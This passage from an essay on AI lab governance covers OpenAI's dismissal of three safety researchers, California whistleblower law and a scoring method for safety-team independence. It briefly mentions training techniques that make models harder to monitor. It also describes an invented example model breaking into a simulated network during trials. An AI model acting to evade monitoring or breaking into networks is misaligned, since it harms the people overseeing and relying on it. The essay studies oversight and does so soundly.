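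On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni each gave a different account of what had happened.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for it while he worked. He says he tried to follow those policies as they existed at the time.

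Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. He says he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News.

Wang's case concerned the executive's email she had opened and seems not to have involved outsiders. She says she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting, and that the IT staff failed to remove her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, with nothing to tell them apart.

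All three denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

The letter ends with three requests: that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, not make its models any harder to monitor, and set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. The letter says that if last month's normal conduct can now lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

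OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

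OpenAI has not named the policies, the documents or the outside organisation, and it has not published any findings from its investigation. It has also not said whether it accuses all three of the same thing. A shared accusation would be odd if Wang's account is right. The three have given only their own side, and neither side has released documents that would settle the matter. There is no public sign that any of the three has sued. In November OpenAI invited outside assessors, as the three had asked, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member.

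### Applying the law to the three

Before the three published their letter, Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law and policy, as having no firm view yet on the dismissals. But Bullock wrote that California law protects whistleblowers only when they go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one.

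Bullock's reading of the California statutes is correct. All three researchers probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since they assessed the kinds of risk it describes. But the law does not protect disclosures to METR, because METR is neither their manager nor a federal authority. Grassley's bill, as introduced, would not have protected those disclosures either, because it covers only reports to government bodies and within the company.

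Korbak, Balesni and Wang also don't describe whistleblowing in their own accounts. Korbak says he was doing the work OpenAI had given him, Balesni says his managers knew what he was doing, and Wang says she clicked on the wrong email. If all of that is true, OpenAI treated them badly, but an employer in California can usually dismiss an at-will employee over a misunderstanding. Retaliation laws protect people who report a danger or a breach, but they don't require a company to treat its employees fairly in other respects.

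They might still have a case if they had earlier raised concerns inside OpenAI. If one of them had told a manager in August that a planned change would break a promise in the company's published framework, that would be a protected disclosure. A dismissal within 90 days would trigger a presumption of retaliation, and OpenAI would have to rebut it and prove its real reason. Nobody has published evidence of such a warning, though people who monitored a company's models may well have given one.

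Luskin mentions that dismissed employees could also sue under judge-made law, claiming that the dismissal violated public policy. All employees in California can bring this claim, without SB 53's restrictions, but they have to connect the dismissal to a policy found in a statute or constitution.

The three could also speak to the government now. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the dismissals as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Speaking to Casar would be riskier because, as Luskin notes, it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

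### Disclosure to outside safety groups

Bullock didn't explain why he thinks the law shouldn't protect disclosures to private groups, but there are good reasons. A government agency has legal duties to protect what it receives, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests. A private group may have weak security or friends at a competitor. If the law protected disclosure to any organisation that described itself as concerned with safety, someone selling trade secrets could use that protection as an excuse. A company also can't investigate an incident calmly if each employee may decide alone which outsiders should see the evidence.

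The opposing view is that few government offices can judge whether a new training method will make a model harder to monitor, whereas METR and a handful of similar groups can. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff see risks first and depend on close work with outside experts to decide how to respond. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter had asked to be able to take concerns to an independent expert organisation for much the same reason. Researchers may well tell neither officials nor experts if the officials may not understand the problem and telling the experts could get them fired.

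Other whistleblower laws already go further than California's. The EU directive protects disclosure to campaign groups and the press under strict conditions. The US Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, can protect a leak to a journalist. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency planned to take marshals off certain long flights despite a warning about hijackings. The agency dismissed him in 2006, and the Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015.

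Bullock's position is sound for private groups in general, but much weaker for evaluators that the company has invited in and bound to confidentiality. These evaluators already see company secrets, so an employee who gives them one more relevant document adds little risk. A legislature could add them to the list of protected recipients, with an exception for technical details unrelated to the concern. American trade secret law already gives similar immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

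OpenAI could do most of this without a new law by giving each employee who works with an assessor a written list of what they may share and with whom. Such a list would have protected Korbak if his account is right, and made OpenAI's accusation much easier to prove if it isn't.

### What a successful claim achieves

An employee who claims retaliation has to prove why the company acted, and the company usually has another explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. This may not have been retaliation, but as Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody could prove that it was.

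A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California court in June 2026, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He claims that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, Grok.

Results under older laws give some reason for pessimism. In a 2007 study of more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower rules, law professor Richard Moberly found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. Some of the losing claims were surely weak, and others ended in private settlements, but Moberly also found that officials had read the law too narrowly. SB 53 may do better because it sets employers a demanding standard of proof and courts can grant injunctions early, whereas MacLean waited nearly nine years.

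Winning a retaliation case, even quickly, would mostly help one person. A judge might order the company to reinstate a dismissed assessor and pay the legal fees, but the order would not restore the team's computing power, reopen a cancelled study or make colleagues willing to share information with someone the company says it doesn't trust. There may be no retaliation claim at all if management closes a project without punishing anybody, as happened with most of the safety teams that OpenAI broke up.

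When OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, it also lost two of the people who were investigating why its newest models had become harder to monitor and trying to get other companies to agree on limits. It isn't publicly known who took over that work. Suing for lost pay would not let either man resume it.

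## A worked assessment of a team's independence

Anyone thinking of joining a safety team is better off learning how well the company protects it before a dispute than after one. A few documents, some careful interviews and the history of one awkward finding can reveal much of this. An outsider can collect part of this evidence, a job candidate somewhat more, and a board member nearly all of it.

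### Documents and interviews

The useful documents are mostly dull ones:

- the head of safety's contract, with the terms of any share awards;
- dated organisation charts for the past two years, which reveal changes of boss;
- the rule on what the board's safety committee receives, and the dates of its meetings;
- the team's requests for computing power over the past year, with the answers;
- a list of every study that managers approved, and what became of each;
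- the complaints policy, and how many complaints the company upheld.

A candidate will not get all of these records, and a refusal proves little, because companies keep them confidential for ordinary reasons. But candidates can read their own contract before signing and ask who would have to approve their first paper. If three interviewers give different answers, the company has probably never settled the question.

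In interviews, it is better to ask about events than about feelings. People can answer "Do you feel supported?" with a polite yes, but answering "When did you last lose an argument about a launch, and what did you do next?" takes a dated account of what happened. The people to interview include the head of safety, a junior researcher, the engineer who allocates the chips, an executive whose launch the team held up, and at least two people who have left. Those who left may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, so interviewers should ask them about that first. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, marked Meta down for enforcing such an agreement.

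### Following an unwelcome finding

The most telling check is to trace one result that threatened to lose the company money or embarrass it, from the first message about it to the final decision. The assessor needs to know who heard about the result and how soon, which passages were cut from the draft, and whether the company then changed the model, the launch date or only the wording. The assessor should also find out where the person who made the finding works now.

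An assessor can judge the redactions by the four criteria that METR (2026) applied to Anthropic's sabotage report, including how much is redacted and whether the stated reasons justify it.

A company will offer the example that makes it look best. OpenAI, for instance, could point to GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled after a bad assessment. A researcher, not a manager, should therefore choose the finding to examine, and the assessor should ask for a second one that management rejected. If nobody at a company that has released several powerful models can name an unwelcome finding, either the team isn't looking very hard or its results don't reach anyone who would remember them.

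### A scale from 0 to 3

The written rules still matter because they are what remains after management changes. The assessment scores each protection by who can undo it.

| Score | Who can undo the protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | The executive whose plans the finding threatens, at will |
| 1 | That executive, after giving notice |
| 2 | Only the board |
| 3 | Nobody, without the consent of a body outside the company |

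The score should reflect the easiest way around a rule. A contract that forbids dismissal but lets an executive move the researcher to another project scores a 0. "Only the board" scores a 2 only if the executive does not control it. A statute scores a 3 because nobody in the company can repeal it.

It also helps to score protections separately for each kind of finding. California's SB 53 protects many warnings about biological weapons but hardly any about harm to lonely users, so one company could earn a 3 for the first and a 0 for the second. The scale measures only how hard a protection is to remove, so a budget permanently fixed at one GPU would score 3.

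### An illustration: Larkfield AI

Larkfield is an invented company, and its figures are made up to show how the method works. It has 1,200 employees, 24 of them on safety. Its next model is due out in 21 days. The head of safety tells the vice president for products that the model broke into a simulated office network in three of ten early trials. A proper test would take 6,000 GPU-days, or 12 days on the team's 500 GPUs. If the result holds, repairs will delay the launch by eight weeks, and each week of delay will cost $5 million.

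| Protection | Larkfield's rule (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The vice president must give the board 30 days' notice, with reasons | 1 |
| Reporting line | The head of safety may write to the directors at any time, and only the board can change this | 2 |
| Budget | The board sets it each year, and only the board can cut it | 2 |
| Computing power | The vice president can reassign the team's GPUs at any time | 0 |
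| Publication | Reviewers may cut only on listed grounds, and an outside arbiter must agree to any change in the rule | 3 |
| Complaints | State law requires an anonymous channel | 3 |

Suppose the vice president follows Larkfield's rule exactly, gives the head of safety notice on day 1, citing "a change of priorities", and sends them home on full pay. The notice runs out on day 31. When the model goes on sale on day 21, the head of safety is still an employee but has no access to it. A letter to the directors could describe only ten early trials, which the vice president can fairly call inconclusive.

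Whether the vice president would want to do this depends partly on a simple sum. Removal pays if

*G* > *p* × *C*

where *G* is the gain from removing the person, *p* is the chance that outsiders learn the reason, and *C* is what that exposure would cost. At Larkfield *G* is $50 million, of which $40 million comes from launching on time and $10 million from having a more accommodating head of safety at later launches. *C* is $120 million in lost customers, fines and departing staff. The last three rows of the table each add one protection to the 30-day notice.

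| Protection (invented figures) | *G* | *p* | Expected cost | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | 20% | $24m | Yes, by $26m |
| 30 days' notice | $50m | 25% | $30m | Yes, by $20m |
| Notice, plus $4m owed to the person removed | $50m | 25% | $34m | Yes, by $16m |
| Notice, plus an outside assessor who sees every assessment and may publish | $50m | 60% | $72m | No, by $22m |
| Notice, plus a 60-day inquiry and a board vote, with access kept throughout | $10m | 25% | $30m | No, by $20m |

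Requiring notice changes little because it barely affects the chance of exposure, which would have to pass about 42% (50 ÷ 120) before removal stopped being worthwhile. An outside assessor raises the chance well above that. The inquiry, which resembles the one in the specimen clause, reduces the gain from removal because the head of safety is still at work on launch day, so removal can no longer save the launch date.

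The vice president may also weigh removal in terms of personal finances. Removal would secure a $2 million bonus for launching on time, but it would carry a 25% chance of being exposed and losing a job worth $5 million, an expected cost of $1.25 million. If the chance of exposure were 60%, the expected cost would rise to $3 million, and removal would no longer pay for the vice president either.

Nobody could estimate these numbers well at a real company, and the sum leaves out any harm the model might do after launch. It also doesn't help with an executive who moves people around in good faith without calculating anything. It is useful because it requires the designer of a new protection to specify which term the protection is supposed to change, and by how much.

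### Why the scores should stay separate

If Larkfield adopted the 60-day inquiry and the board vote, its score for dismissal would rise from 1 to 2 and its average from 1.8 to 2.0. A reader could take that average to mean that only the board can interfere with the safety team.

The vice president keeps the head of safety in the job but lends 400 of the team's 500 GPUs to the product group. The test now takes 60 days instead of 12, so it is only about a third finished when the model goes on sale. Because nobody has lost a job, the chance that outsiders hear of it is perhaps 5%. The expected cost of their finding out is therefore $6 million, compared with the $40 million gained by launching on time.

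When Larkfield also reserves the GPUs so that only the board can reassign them, the team finishes on day 13. The directors then have the full results eight days before the launch, though they may still approve it.

An average hides this because it lets a strong protection offset a missing one. Larkfield's score of 3 for publication doesn't help its team run a test. The lowest score is a better summary, though it can understate a team's independence when one protection substitutes for another, as when a researcher who can't publish can still warn the board. It is safest to keep all the scores and check, for each low one, whether an executive could stop the work at that point alone.

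### What published indexes measure

The best-known public rating, the Future of Life Institute's index, does use averages. For the July 2026 edition, the institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+. Its B+ for sharing information helped make up for a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic had also received a C+ in the previous edition, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Between the two editions, it weakened its promise to pause development unilaterally if the risks grew too high, but its overall grade did not change.

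The index's grade for governance and accountability comes closest to measuring independence. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, while four of the other five companies failed. The grade rests on four indicators, one about the company's legal structure and three about whistleblowing. None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to whether a company can dismiss its assessors at will, who controls their chips, or who can block their papers. One indicator does track published safety research, but a company can publish plenty of research with welcome findings and withhold the rest.

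Some of the reviewers' comments go further than the indicators. The reviewers urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They also compared companies' whistleblowing policies with what had happened in practice, and thought practice fell short of policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. A job candidate would probably find that comparison the most useful part of the index.

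The institute concedes that it must accept companies' official reports as true and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. A low grade can also reflect a company's failure to respond. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C grade does not reflect the July reorganisation or the October dismissals.

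Other ratings cover less. The nonprofit SaferAI grades companies' published safety frameworks, which the index also draws on. When the institute published, the website AI Lab Watch had last been updated in September 2025.

### Rating Anthropic from outside

Anthropic is a reasonable company to try the scale on, since it has the best governance grade and publishes more than most. The scores below are for staff who assess catastrophic risks. The executives whose plans their work might threaten are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

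| Protection | Score | Basis | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | 0, presumed | California's at-will rule | Any special terms in assessors' contracts |
| Reports to the board | 2, perhaps 1 | The scaling policy, which in its 2025 version only the board could change | How much of each report directors read |
| Budget and computing power | Unknown | No known public quota | Requests, refusals and waiting times |
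| Publication by staff | 0 | Company approval, on unpublished grounds | Papers that managers stopped |
| Complaints about catastrophic risk | 3 | SB 53 | How many there were and how they ended |
| Outside assessors' access | 0 or 1 | Agreements with METR and Accenture | Notice periods and renewal terms |

The score for reports to the board is doubtful because of who controls the board. The trust was meant to elect three of the five directors eventually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's plans for a stock market listing as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special share of their own. He writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are both founders.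 If he is right, "only the board" may mean little more than the people under criticism and their oldest colleagues. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the terms could still change before the listing.

The company scores 0 for publication even though it let its staff publish the study of disempowering conversations. Good behaviour earns no points on this scale because a new executive could end it without breaking any rule.

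Outside assessors score low on access. METR's six evaluators can publish without a company veto, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but that protects their reports and doesn't secure their continued presence at the company. Anthropic would still find it awkward to send them away, because it announced their arrival itself and says it has signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators. In the Larkfield sum, their presence raises the chance of exposure despite their low score for access.

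Money is a weak point here too. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic admitted that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The fees may be small for Accenture as a whole but could matter a good deal to Faculty, the specialist unit that leads the work.

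An outsider can also partly trace what happened to one unwelcome finding at Anthropic, about how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. After criticising the February report in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so the criticism evidently reached someone who could act on it.

The August report's public estimate was more confident than its private one, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public estimate to investors on 14 August. Readers learned of the difference 12 weeks later, when METR published its assessment.

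This is a fairly good result by industry standards. The finding came out, Anthropic let the awkward comparison stand, and METR stayed. But the finding came out late and through visitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether any Anthropic staff argued for the franker wording in August, or who decided against it.

Some of the relevant documents probably exist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions that METR read five passages missing from the public version of the February report, as well as a draft of an internal review of that report. A director who wanted to know how Anthropic treats its own critics could ask for any internal review of the August report, and for the drafts of the report from before and after that review.
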